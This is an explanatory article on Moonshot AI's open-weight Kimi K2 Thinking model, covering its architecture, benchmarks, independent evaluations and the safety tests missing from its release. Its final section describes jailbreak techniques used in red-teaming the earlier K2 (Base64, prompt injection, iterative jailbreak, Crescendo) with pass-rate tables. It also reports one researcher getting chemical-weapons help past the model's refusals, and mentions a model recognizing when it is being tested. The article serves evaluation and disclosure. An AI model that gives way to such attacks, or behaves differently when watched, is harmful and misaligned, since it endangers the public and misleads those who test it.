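# Kimi K2 Thinking: Moonshot AI's November 2025 Release and Its Model Card

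## What is Kimi K2 Thinking, and how does it work through long tasks?

Kimi K2 Thinking is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the trained numbers, or parameters, that determine its output) and run it on their own machines under a modified MIT license. It is also a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it answers. Moonshot designed it for jobs with many steps, such as researching a question across dozens of web pages or writing and debugging a program. The company's central claim in its release post, *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, is that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. A tool call is a request from the model to an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, which returns a result.

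Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in March 2023 with two friends from Tsinghua University, and the company first became known for its chatbot, Kimi. The K2 line began in July 2025 with Kimi K2, which answers without extended reasoning. In September, K2 0905 doubled the context window, the most text the model can process at once, to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). K2 Thinking came two months later. Later models include K2.5 (January 2026), which added image and video input; K2.6 (April), which focused on coding; and K2.7 Code (June), which specializes in coding. K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The newest model is K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described it in October as K3 with further training.

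### The network and its training

K2 Thinking has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of the network is split into many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. All but one of its 61 layers contain 384 experts. In each of those layers, the model selects 8 experts for each token, and one further shared expert processes every token. Input and output are text only. These details are in the model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model, its test results and its use. The hosting company FriendliAI reproduces the card in full.

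Those experts contain nearly all of the model's weights. Each expert has three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, or about 44 million in total. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, that comes to roughly 1.01 trillion. Each token passes through about 2% of the experts.

Moonshot kept this design unchanged from K2, and *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) explains the reasons for it. In small-scale experiments that held the number of active experts at 8, increasing the total number of experts kept improving the model's predictions. A model with 48 times as many experts as it uses per token reached a given accuracy with 1.69 times less computation than one with 8 times as many. The team also halved the number of attention heads (the components that relate each token to the others) from the 128 in DeepSeek-V3, a model whose architecture K2 otherwise resembles. Keeping 128 would have increased the computation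 needed to run the model on a 128,000-token text by 83% and lowered its prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2%. The team chose to save the computation because K2 was meant to work through long inputs.

Most of what Moonshot has published about training concerns this earlier K2. The Kimi Team first trained it to predict text, using NVIDIA's H800 chips and 15.5 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Post-training then turned the text predictor into a usable assistant. For this stage, the team generated large numbers of example tool-use sessions and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, noted that K2 Thinking has the same architecture and parameter count as K2 Instruct, the post-trained version of K2, and that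 Moonshot's announcement mentions only post-training. The new abilities therefore presumably came from different and more extensive post-training.

*Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's specific training methods and datasets as undisclosed. NVIDIA's own card for the model, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, also lists how the training data was collected and labelled as undisclosed. The often-repeated training cost of $4.6 million is uncertain too. It came from an unnamed source of the broadcaster CNBC, and Lv (2025) reported in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* that Yang said it "is not an official number". Yang added that the cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments make up much of it.

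### The agent loop

A language model produces text, so it needs a separate program to search the web or run code. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with such a program, choosing actions and receiving the results until the task is done.

The sample code in FriendliAI's copy of the card shows the whole mechanism. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs. The model's reply includes a marker showing why it stopped. If the marker indicates a tool call, the program runs the tool with the model's inputs, adds the model's message and the tool's result to the conversation, and sends everything back. If the marker indicates an ordinary ending, the loop stops and the last message is the answer. A research run of 300 steps uses the same loop, though the sample's only tool is a placeholder that reports sunny weather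 for every city.

K2 Thinking also writes out its reasoning between tool calls, not only before the first one, which is known as interleaved thinking. This was still rare among open-weight models in November 2025. Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, however, that Anthropic's Claude was already known for it and that MiniMax M2, another Chinese open-weight model, had arrived with it three days earlier. Moonshot's team told users in a Reddit session, summarized in Moonshot AI's *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap*, that interleaved thinking was one of the project's challenges and "takes a lot of work to get right".

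Moonshot's showcase is a PhD-level mathematics problem (in probability, according to *Top Agentic Results*) that the model solved through 23 interleaved reasoning and tool calls. *Moonshot AI's K2 Thinking Model Takes a Different Approach to Problem Solving*, a trade-press account, reports that the model searched for relevant papers, read documentation, wrote code to test hypotheses, and changed its approach as results came in. Interleaving likely helps here because the model can reason about each result before its next move. If a short program shows that a guessed formula fails for small cases, for example, the model needs to work out what went wrong, which it couldn't do if it had done all its reasoning at the start.

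Still, this is one success that Moonshot chose, and its 23 steps are far fewer than 200 or 300. For longer runs, Moonshot only asserts in the card that K2 Thinking stays coherent where earlier models "degrade after 30–50 steps". It did not name those models or report a test that varied the number of steps. Lambert also thought the ability was less of a technical feat than its reception suggested, because long chains of tool calls tend to emerge on their own during reinforcement learning when a model has to search to get the right answer. Closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 already produced them, so the novelty was having this ability in a model that anyone could download.

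### When the context window fills

Every turn of the loop makes the conversation longer, and the window holds 256,000 tokens. In its web-search tests Moonshot allowed up to 300 steps, with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning in each:

300 × 24,000 = 7,200,000 tokens

That is about 28 times the window, not counting the text of any web pages. These figures are upper limits, and real runs presumably stay well below them, but much shorter steps could still overflow the window. For 300 steps to fit in full, each could average only about 850 tokens, including reasoning and tool results, and one ordinary web page can take more than that.

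So a long run depends on what the surrounding program removes from the input. According to a footnote to Moonshot's benchmark table, the program hides all previous tool outputs when tool results push the input past the limit. As worded, this removes search results, page texts and code output, but keeps the original question, the model's calls and its reasoning. A figure that the model found on a web page at step 12 is still available at step 200 if the model copied it into its reasoning. Otherwise, the model has to fetch the page again or continue without the figure.

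Hiding tool outputs would not free enough room in runs with very long reasoning. Eleven steps at the maximum of 24,000 tokens would overflow the window with reasoning alone. Either steps are usually far shorter than that, which seems likely, or Moonshot's program also discards old reasoning, but the footnote doesn't specify which.

Moonshot did not report how K2 Thinking performs with the rule switched off, but it published a similar comparison for the model's successor. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* lists a score of 60.6 without context management and 74.9 with it, for the same weights. The rule had changed by then. According to the copy of the K2.5 card at the hosting company DeepInfra, the program used a "discard-all" strategy on BrowseComp, kept only the latest round of tool messages on another test, and on the remaining search tests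 dropped nothing and counted any task that outgrew the window as failed. The 14-point gap means that performance on long tasks depends on both the model and the program that runs it. People who download K2 Thinking get only the model, and the sample loop in its card has no rule for a full window, so they have to write their own. Even Moonshot's chat website ran the model with fewer tools and steps at launch, and Moonshot warned that results there might fall short of the published scores.

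Long runs are also slow, because each step has to wait for the one before. Moonshot's team said in the Reddit session that their training favored using more thinking tokens to get better results. The day after the release, Artificial Analysis measured about 8 tokens per second on Moonshot's standard service and about 50 on its faster one. At those speeds, a run that used its entire reasoning allowance of 7.2 million tokens would take more than ten days on the standard service, or 40 hours on the faster one. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes it as a weakness of K2 Thinking that running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. K2.5 addresses this with Agent Swarm, in which the model splits a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. Moonshot AI said that Agent Swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, and can cut running time by a factor of up to 4.5.

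### INT4 weights

The other way to make long runs practical is to generate each token faster. To generate a token, the chip has to fetch all the active weights from memory, so smaller weights mean faster output. K2 Instruct stored its weights in 8 bits each, while K2 Thinking stores its expert weights as 4-bit integers (INT4), which can take only 16 different values.

Squeezing a finished model into so few values introduces rounding errors. Reasoning models suffer more than most, as Moonshot explained in the card, because their outputs are so long. Its answer was quantization-aware training, which exposes the model to the rounding while it is still learning. Moonshot devoted only a paragraph to the method, but LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026), by engineers who rebuilt it in open-source software, sets out the steps. The training program keeps a precise 16-bit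 copy of every weight. Before each calculation it takes the weights in small groups, computes a scale *s* for each group, and replaces every weight *w* with a rounded version:

*s* = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 7

rounded *w* = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.07, the scale is 0.01, and a weight of 0.034 becomes 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The model then produces its output with the rounded weights, so the training error includes any damage from rounding, and the program corrects the precise copies accordingly. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value or the output, so the error would give no direction for adjusting the weight. The program therefore ignores the rounding step when it computes the corrections. Once training ends, it rounds the weights permanently and stores the integers.

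LMSYS also tested each half of this method alone. When the model used INT4 weights without being trained for them, the mismatch between the model in training and the model in use grew as training went on. Training for INT4 but running the model without it also went badly, because the weights had adapted to rounding that was no longer there. With both halves in place, further training of K2 Thinking on mathematics problems went about as well as at 16 bits. This is decent outside support for the method, though the tests covered mathematics and not runs of hundreds of tool calls. Moonshot calls the compression "lossless" and says it roughly doubles speed, but published no comparison with an uncompressed version. It did run all its benchmarks in INT4, so the scores describe the model that people download.

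At half a byte each, 1 trillion weights would take 500 GB. The release is about 594 GB, against just over 1 TB for K2 Instruct. Part of the excess comes from the layers outside the experts, which Moonshot did not compress. The scales account for more of it. The chipmaker AMD, describing the format in K2.5, gives one scale for every 32 weights. If the scales and the uncompressed weights take 16 bits each, the sum comes out almost exactly right:

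| Part of the model | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Expert weights, 4 bits each | 1,015 billion | 507 GB |
| Scales, one per 32 expert weights | 32 billion | 63 GB |
| All other weights | about 11.5 billion | 23 GB |
| Total | | 593 GB |

The saving affects who can run the model. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, reported that it ran on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. K2 Instruct, at its original precision, would have left no memory free to run it on those machines.

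### Heavy mode

Moonshot used a procedure it calls heavy mode for some of the model's highest scores. The program starts eight attempts at the same problem at once, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The model then reviews all eight outputs and writes one final answer. Moonshot says the model "reflectively aggregates" the outputs, which suggests that it weighs their content rather than just counting their answers, as a simple vote would.

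Heavy mode should help most when errors are accidental, since eight attempts are unlikely to all make the same mistake. A misconception that all eight share would probably survive. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, heavy mode raised Moonshot's reported score from 44.9% to 51.0%, using eight times the usual computation according to *Top Agentic Results*. Like the rule for a full context window, heavy mode is a procedure around the model and is not included in the downloadable weights. Moonshot described it in a single sentence that left out the instructions it gave the model for combining the attempts, so outsiders can build something similar but cannot be sure of matching it.

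## Did independent tests bear out Moonshot's claims?

Independent tests mostly bore out Moonshot's claims about knowledge and mathematics, but less so its claims about coding. Three outside organizations evaluated the model soon after its release: Artificial Analysis, the nonprofit METR, and the US government's AI testing body CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). None of them published results for the two benchmarks that Moonshot advertised most, Humanity's Last Exam with tools and BrowseComp, so those scores still rest on the company's own tests. They didn't publish counts of tool calls either, so the evidence on runs of 200 to 300 calls is indirect.

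### The scores in the model card

In FriendliAI's copy of the card, Moonshot compared K2 Thinking with several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The main results are below, in percent. An asterisk marks a score that Moonshot measured itself because it found no published one.

| Test | Task | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
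|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, with tools | Answer expert-level questions in over 100 subjects | 44.9 | 41.7* | 32.0* |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 60.2 | 54.9 | 24.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete jobs on a computer's command line | 47.1 | 43.8 | 51.0 |

K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on three of these four tests, but across all 27 comparisons in the full table it won 11, lost 15 and tied one. Some of the losses are tiny, such as 94.5 against 94.6 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The larger ones include HealthBench, a test of medical advice (58.0 against 67.2), and OJ-Bench, a set of competitive programming problems (48.7 against 56.2). K2 Thinking won 16 of 24 comparisons with Claude, but lost all four that tested it as a coding agent, editing files and running commands. Moonshot AI wrote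 in its release post that K2 Thinking "matches or surpasses" frontier models on a wide range of tasks, which is fair if "matches" includes losses of a point or two.

K2 Thinking led GPT-5 on HLE only with tools. Without them, K2 Thinking scored 23.9 and GPT-5 scored 26.3. Search, a code interpreter and a web browser added 21 points to K2 Thinking's score and about 15 to GPT-5's. On BrowseComp, K2 Thinking scored about twice the human baseline of 29.2% that Moonshot cited.

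### The conditions behind the scores

HLE includes some questions with images, which K2 Thinking can't process, so Moonshot used only the text questions. On those, Moonshot measured 41.7 for GPT-5 with tools, while OpenAI's published score on the full exam is 35.2. K2 Thinking scored 44.9, which is 3.2 points higher than GPT-5 on the same questions. Comparing it with OpenAI's published score instead would overstate the lead as 9.7 points.

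Moonshot's heavy-mode comparison may have this flaw. It set K2 Thinking's 51.0 against OpenAI's official 42.0 for GPT-5 Pro. Moonshot didn't specify which questions the 42.0 covers, but it probably includes the ones with images. Otherwise, GPT-5 Pro would have beaten ordinary GPT-5 by only 0.3 points on the same questions, which would be strange.

Moonshot also blocked the model's access to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, because HLE answers may leak from it. With the site unblocked, K2 Thinking scored 51.3, which is 6.4 points higher. That gain is twice its lead over GPT-5 and slightly more than heavy mode added. Moonshot was right to block the site, and it was candid in publishing the difference, which it didn't have to do. Still, copies of the questions can turn up elsewhere on the web. If access to one site can add 6 points, any HLE score with web access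 is somewhat suspect, including the rivals'.

Ten of GPT-5's 27 scores come from Moonshot's own runs. K2 Thinking won six of those ten comparisons but only five of the other 17. This is more likely because seven of the ten re-tests involve tools, where K2 Thinking is at its best, than because Moonshot tested GPT-5 carelessly. There are some signs that Moonshot took care with competitors' scores. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the benchmark's creators had given GPT-5 65.6, but Moonshot reran it and reported 76.0. For xAI's Grok 4 on HLE, Moonshot measured 38.6 but printed the 41.0 that xAI had announced.

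The coding scores depend on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. For SWE-bench Verified, Moonshot adapted its in-house harness from the open-source SWE-agent, limiting how much context the command-line and editing tools could use and rewriting the instructions to suit the tasks. It took the scores for GPT-5 and Claude from public sources, so those models presumably ran in other harnesses, which alone could produce a gap of a few points. Terminal-Bench is a cleaner comparison because Moonshot used the default harness and took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard for that harness. On that benchmark, K2 Thinking scored between GPT-5 and Claude.

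The BrowseComp comparison has a similar problem. GPT-5's 54.9 is a published figure, while K2 Thinking was run in a program with its own rule for handling a full context window. Context management added 14 points to K2.5's score on this test, and K2 Thinking led GPT-5 by only 5.3, so it's hard to know how much of that lead comes from the model. Moonshot's choice to test in INT4 was sounder, and Lambert at Interconnects called it the fair way to test.

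### Artificial Analysis: a high score and a lot of tokens

Artificial Analysis combined ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use in its Intelligence Index. K2 Thinking scored 67, the highest of any open-weight model at the time. The next best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, both scored 61. Among closed models, only GPT-5 did better. On HLE without tools, Artificial Analysis measured 22.3, which is close to the card's 23.9 and gives no reason to doubt Moonshot's figure.

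K2 Thinking's most notable result was 93% on τ²-Bench Telecom, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent and uses tools to resolve problems. No model that Artificial Analysis had tested scored higher. K2 Thinking's second place on the company's index for agents is mostly due to this one test, so the ranking is weaker evidence of general skill with tools than it appears.

K2 Thinking did less well on coding. It came second on LiveCodeBench, sixth on a harder version of Terminal-Bench, and seventh on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. It ranks first on SciCode in Moonshot's model card, but among only five models and by a tenth of a point over Claude. It was still first or joint first among open-weight models on all three tests.

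K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens to complete the index, more than any model before it. That was about twice as many as GPT-5 and 2.5 times as many as DeepSeek V3.2. At Moonshot's standard price of $2.50 per million output tokens, those tokens account for $350 of the $356 that Artificial Analysis reported for the run. GPT-5 cost about 2.5 times as much to run, and DeepSeek V3.2 a ninth as much. K2 Thinking was cheap for its level only on Moonshot's slower, standard service. On the faster service, the same run cost $1,172, and only Grok 4 was more expensive.

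### CAISI: weaker on cyber and coding tasks

CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published its findings on 12 December. It concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. These are its scores, in percent, with the most relevant rivals:

| Area | Test | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
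|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 50.5 | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU (multilingual) | 83.2 | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| Science | GPQA | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
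| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

On question-and-answer tests, CAISI's scores roughly matched or exceeded those on the card. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 83.8 against Moonshot's 84.5. On MMLU-Pro, it measured 89.3 against Moonshot's 84.6, and found the model half a point behind GPT-5, compared with 2.5 points on the card.

Coding is different. SWE-bench Verified appears in both tables:

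| | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's card | 71.3 | 74.9 | 3.6 |
| CAISI | 56.2 | 63.0 | 6.8 |
| Drop | 15.1 | 11.9 | |

Both models scored much lower in CAISI's tests, so most of the drop must come from CAISI's setup rather than anything Moonshot did. But K2 Thinking lost 3.2 points more than GPT-5, which nearly doubled the gap between them. The most likely cause is Moonshot's in-house harness, which presumably suited its own model better than CAISI's did. Chance could also explain some of the extra loss, since each of CAISI's scores has a standard error of about 2 points if it ran all 500 tasks once. K2 Thinking trails GPT-5 on this test in both sets of results.

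K2 Thinking had its largest deficits on the cyber tests. It trailed GPT-5 by 15 points on CVE-Bench, which requires a model to exploit known security flaws in web applications, and by more than 33 on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest challenges. On Cybench it also lost to gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. CAISI wrote that K2 Thinking improved on the previous open-weight frontier, which is true of the other seven tests but not of Cybench.

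CAISI's summary is harsher than its table on cyber and mathematics. It called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 in every area, "in particular cyber and mathematical reasoning", but those two areas contain the biggest gains. K2 Thinking scored 13.8 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench, an increase of more than a third. On SMT 2025, a student mathematics tournament, it got 6.9% of answers wrong, half of DeepSeek V3.1's 13.8%, and it scored higher than GPT-5. The gains were modest in coding (1.4 points) and general knowledge (1 point or less), and there was no gain on Cybench. CAISI may have meant that most of the improvement was in cyber and mathematics, which would fit the numbers. The average gain across the eight tests is 4.3 points, so "modest" is reasonable overall, but not for mathematics or CVE-Bench.

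CAISI also tested for political censorship, a subject outside Moonshot's benchmark claims. It asked the model questions in four languages and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the answers agreed with. In Chinese the share was about 26%, similar to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English it was 7%, and CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since its earlier report on DeepSeek, so the percentages in the two reports aren't comparable.

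A month after release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. The comparison with gpt-oss is a bit unfair because the smaller gpt-oss model runs on an ordinary laptop and K2 Thinking doesn't. But R1 is about as large as K2 Thinking, so size can't explain the tenfold gap. Download counts exclude people who used the model through Moonshot's service or another host.

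### Runs of 200 to 300 tool calls

Moonshot's benchmark results don't show whether the model stays coherent over 200 to 300 calls. The card gives step limits of 120 on HLE and 300 on the search tests, so no HLE run reached 200 steps, though some search runs may have. Moonshot didn't publish how many calls runs typically used or how the success rate varied with their length. A model could score 60.2 on BrowseComp by usually finding the answer within 40 calls, even if it usually failed when it needed 200. Moonshot could easily have checked this by plotting success against the number of calls, or by running the same questions with limits of 50, 100 and 300.

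The closest outside evidence comes from METR, though it does not count tool calls. METR, based in Berkeley, studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them, or estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve relating task length to success. The horizon measures difficulty, not running time. AI agents usually take much less time than humans on the tasks they complete.

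METR added K2 Thinking on 19 November 2025, with a 50% time horizon of about 58 minutes, compared with 2 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5 on the same version of the tasks. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong analysis, pointed out that 58 minutes is on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. By this measure K2 Thinking was about nine months behind, while the model card shows it roughly level with GPT-5, which was three months old.

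The fitted curve gives a sense of what the gap means in practice. METR fits it to the logarithm of task length, so for a task that takes a human *t* minutes it has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / 58)^*k*)

The exponent *k* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes, which makes *k* about 0.88. For a 138-minute task, which GPT-5 completes half the time, the formula puts K2 Thinking's chance of success at about 32%.

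Repeated attempts would not help K2 Thinking much on the longest tasks. A LessWrong user had argued in *louismegatron's shortform* that trying twice could make up for a 32% success rate, since two independent attempts would succeed at least once 54% of the time, and K2 Thinking was much cheaper than slightly newer American models. Other users doubted that the attempts were independent, and louismegatron confirmed this by checking METR's results for individual tasks. Past a certain length, K2 Thinking almost always failed, on tasks that the American models could sometimes complete. This is evidence against the strong reading of Moonshot's claim, in which the model keeps making progress for as long as it keeps making calls.

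The independent tests don't rule out the weak reading of Moonshot's claim. METR doesn't count a task as long if it splits easily into independent pieces, and gives the example of searching for needles in an enormous haystack. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A web search of 300 calls can consist mostly of independent lookups, so K2 Thinking may well make 300 calls in a row without losing track of the question and still fail at two hours of connected engineering work.

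METR's 58-minute figure may be too low. METR keeps many of its tasks private, so it needs an outside host that doesn't retain data to test open-weight models, and it ran K2 Thinking through Novita AI. *How far behind are open models* warns that such hosts sometimes run a model slightly worse than its developer does, because of bugs that are hard to detect. But it also found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests and only 4 to 6 months on public ones. It suggests that their developers train toward the public tests or don't fully filter the answers out of the training data. K2 Thinking's results fit that pattern, but degraded hosting would also produce it, and METR's single figure isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

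The exact horizon is uncertain anyway. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error should shift all models roughly together, so GPT-5's lead, a factor of 2.4, is more reliable than either model's horizon alone. But the models have to be compared on the same version of the tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the current version has 228 tasks, up from 170, and twice as many that take 8 hours or more. GPT-5's horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes on the new tasks, and METR has no figure for K2 Thinking on them.

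Agents have improved a lot since then. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to METR's measurements of November 2026.

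## What did the release say about safety, and what was missing?

Moonshot published no safety results for K2 Thinking. The model card and blog post include no tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, no description of safeguards, and no level of risk above which the company would withhold a model. Moonshot may have run such tests privately, and it had published some for K2 four months earlier. But companies deciding in November 2025 whether to host or build on the new model had no safety results for it from Moonshot.

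### The card and the blog post, part by part

FriendliAI's copy of the model card has no section on limitations, risks or unsuitable uses. Its eight sections cover the model's main features, its architecture, benchmark results, INT4 compression, the software that can run the model, sample code, the license and third-party notices. The benchmark results and their footnotes take up much of the document.

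The blog post repeats the main scores and adds demonstrations and some claims about writing. It comes closest to discussing safety in a paragraph on personal and emotional questions, where Moonshot AI promises "more empathy and balance" but gives no results, such as how the model responds to a user who mentions self-harm. The card does include HealthBench, the test of medical advice, which is relevant to user harm. K2 Thinking scored higher on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but lower than GPT-5.

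Tests on these subjects are missing from both documents:

- **Refusals:** how often the model turns down harmful requests, and how often it turns down harmless ones by mistake.
- **Dangerous knowledge:** how much it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, beyond what they could find with a search engine.
- **Cyber misuse:** how well it can find and exploit security flaws.
- **Manipulation:** whether users can talk it out of a refusal (a jailbreak), or whether text on a web page can take control of it (a prompt injection).
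- **Misaligned behavior:** whether it deceives users, cheats on tasks or takes actions that nobody asked for.

CAISI measured the model's cyber abilities soon afterwards, but published no tests of its refusals or safeguards.

Prompt injection matters more for K2 Thinking than for an ordinary chatbot, because a long search run can read hundreds of pages written by strangers. If each page had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hijacking the model, a run that read 300 pages would have a 26% chance of at least one hijacking. The card's sample code also runs every tool call the model requests without asking for approval. That's fine for a placeholder weather tool, but a developer who reused the code with a tool that sends email or deletes files would have to add their own checks, and the card has no advice on this.

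Moonshot was much more open about how it got its benchmark scores. It published the randomness setting, the limits on reasoning length, the number of repeated runs (32 for the mathematics competitions without tools) and the model that graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. It also disclosed the possible leak of answers through Hugging Face and reported the lower score. These details help outsiders judge what the model can do, which is part of judging its risks.

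### Red-teaming of the earlier K2

The July 2025 technical report, *Kimi K2*, has a safety section, but it covers K2 Instruct, the earlier model without extended reasoning. The Kimi Team red-teamed that model, deliberately attacking it to find failures. They used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that writes hostile prompts and analyzes the responses, and human reviewers checked the results.

The prompts covered 47 topics in five categories, and the team tried several ways of delivering them. A plain request goes in undisguised. Base64 encodes the request as a string of letters and digits. Prompt injection adds text meant to override the model's instructions. An iterative jailbreak keeps rewriting a request to get past the model's refusals, and Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. These are the percentages of cases that K2 Instruct passed:

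| Category | Plain | Base64 | Prompt injection | Iterative jailbreak | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 98.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 64.7 |
| Crime and weapons | 100 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| Misinformation | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 64.0 | 85.7 |
| Privacy | 100 | 100 | 88.3 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Security | 77.8 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 43.9 | 68.3 |

K2 Instruct passed every plain request about crime and weapons, but failed more than 40% of them under either an iterative jailbreak or the Crescendo attack. Other open-weight models had similar trouble. Under the iterative jailbreak, DeepSeek-V3 passed 21% of these cases, DeepSeek-R1 26% and Qwen3 53%. K2 Instruct had the lowest privacy score under the same attack, and on security it tied for last with DeepSeek-R1, at 44% against Qwen3's 78%.

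The samples were small. The team wrote three prompts per topic for each type of attack, or six where the tool supported both English and Chinese. The crime and weapons category had 11 topics and therefore at most 66 prompts per attack, and 57.6% corresponds to 38 of 66. The standard error is about 6 points, so K2 Instruct's lead over Qwen3 could easily be chance, though its lead over the DeepSeek models is too large for that. Chemical and biological weapons were a single topic with at most six prompts per attack. The team reported those results only as part of a category that also includes copyright violations, so readers can't tell how K2 Instruct handled the most dangerous requests.

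These results don't carry over to K2 Thinking. Developers train refusals mostly during post-training, the stage Moonshot changed. Extended reasoning could help a model recognize a disguised harmful request, or give a more useful answer to a harmful one. The Kimi Team also cautioned that some of its tests involve tools and suit agents better than a plain language model, so even the K2 results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave.

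Repeating the tests would not have been a huge job. They covered 47 topics and five types of attack, with at most six prompts for each combination, so there were no more than 1,410 cases. Human review would have taken some time, but Moonshot had already done it once.

One informal test of K2 Thinking itself suggests that its refusals were weak. David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, reported after the release that the model gave detailed help with chemical weapons after minimal effort to get around its refusals. This was one person's test, so it can't establish how often the model would comply. Detailed instructions also don't always make an attack easier, since they might be wrong or already easy to find. Still, basic red-teaming should have caught a weakness that one person can find quickly.

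### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

The best comparison is OpenAI's gpt-oss, because it is also open-weight and came out three months earlier, in August 2025. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss includes tests of refusals and jailbreaks. To find out what an attacker could do with the weights, OpenAI also trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models further, making it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then measured the result against the "High" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of the threshold. Outside experts reviewed the method.

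This kind of test is particularly useful for an open-weight model because an attacker can remove the protection that a refusal test measures. OpenAI's test estimated what the model could do without that protection. Moonshot published neither kind of result for K2 Thinking.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers all the subjects missing from Moonshot's release. It includes tests for deception and sabotage, and it reports that the model sometimes recognized that it was being tested, which makes its good behavior in those tests harder to interpret. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a tier of its safety policy with extra protections against the model helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Some of those protections are filters on Anthropic's servers, and Moonshot could not have forced people who downloaded its weights to use such filters. It's therefore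 unfair to expect the same safeguards from Moonshot, but it could have run the same kinds of tests.

### Why release matters more for open weights

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, add filters, watch for abuse and ban accounts. People who download the weights get only the trained refusals, which they can remove by training the model on examples of compliance. K2 Thinking's license doesn't restrict harmful uses. CAISI said in its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that people who host open-weight models themselves can get around the safeguards, however well the models resist jailbreaks.

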